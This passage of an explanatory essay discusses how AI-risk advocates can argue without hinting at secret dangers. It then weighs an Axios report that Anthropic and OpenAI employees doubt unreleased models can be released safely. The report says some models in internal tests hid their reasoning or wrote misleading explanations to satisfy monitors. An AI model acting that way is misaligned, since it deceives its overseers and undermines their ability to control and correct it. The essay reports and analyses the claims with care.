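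He also noted an obstacle unrelated to secrecy. Any route to extinction that a person can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so a sceptic can say it isn't a danger of superintelligence.

The sceptic's complaint is still reasonable, because an honest expert and a fraud would both say, "I know how it would happen, but it's too dangerous to tell you." We can believe that a chess player will beat us without knowing the moves if that player has beaten everyone else, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence win. Nielsen himself thought that the arguments for and against the danger weren't very good, because the problem is so difficult. He also thought that many people were choosing sides out of loyalty and self-interest.

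Vagueness doesn't always keep a secret either, because revealing that a method exists can help others find it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen recalled that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs.

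The same essay gives a more encouraging example involving mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists think that immune systems would not recognise them and that they could spread unchecked, causing mass extinctions. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Other biologists could judge the explanation for themselves, and the researchers' decision to abandon their own work was evidence that they meant it.

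Advocates can often explain how a danger would work without giving instructions. *AI 2027* made a detailed case that described a biological attack and the events leading up to it, without telling readers how to make the weapon. Sceptics mostly want to know why an AI would turn against people and why nobody would stop it, and an advocate can explain both without helping a terrorist. If some detail is dangerous, the advocate can say what kind of information is missing and show the details to an expert the sceptic trusts.

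Advocates can honestly withhold a dangerous detail if they have one and say they are leaving it out. If they have no detailed case but hint at a secret one, they are lying about the evidence.

### What insiders told Axios

Jacob Coxon said when he resigned that AI executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026) reported a similar gap on a larger scale. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard, and sometimes impossible, to control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people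 monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay its own work even if that proved expensive. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, the spokesperson said. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company said that its employees were wrong or how many of them had these doubts.

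The companies had been open about some things. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had described an unreleased model as noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic said it routinely trained experimental versions it didn't intend to release. In September, Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Anyone following the companies closely knew that they had stronger models than they had released and that senior staff were worried about the pace. The new information was that many employees reportedly doubted whether particular existing models could ever be made safe enough for the public.

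Mills's sources were anonymous, and Davis's coin is a reason for caution. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Readers can't tell how many contented employees Mills spoke to, or whether she looked for any. The headline also called the models "too powerful to ever release", although according to the article some insiders think the problem can be fixed.

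Insiders also disagree about who is most worried. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. But Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, saying that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Both could be true if executives fear superintelligence in general but are less worried than their engineers about the current model.

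A company doesn't deceive the public just by keeping quiet about an internal argument. It has secrets to protect, and its staff will always disagree about something. But it would deceive customers or regulators if it told them a model was under control while knowing that the people who had tested the model thought otherwise. Mills's article doesn't show that either company did this.

Employees who sign confidentiality agreements may have no honest way to tell the public what they think except by resigning, as Coxon did. After the article appeared, Texas congressman Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A congressional committee could question them under oath and also call colleagues who think the models are safe.
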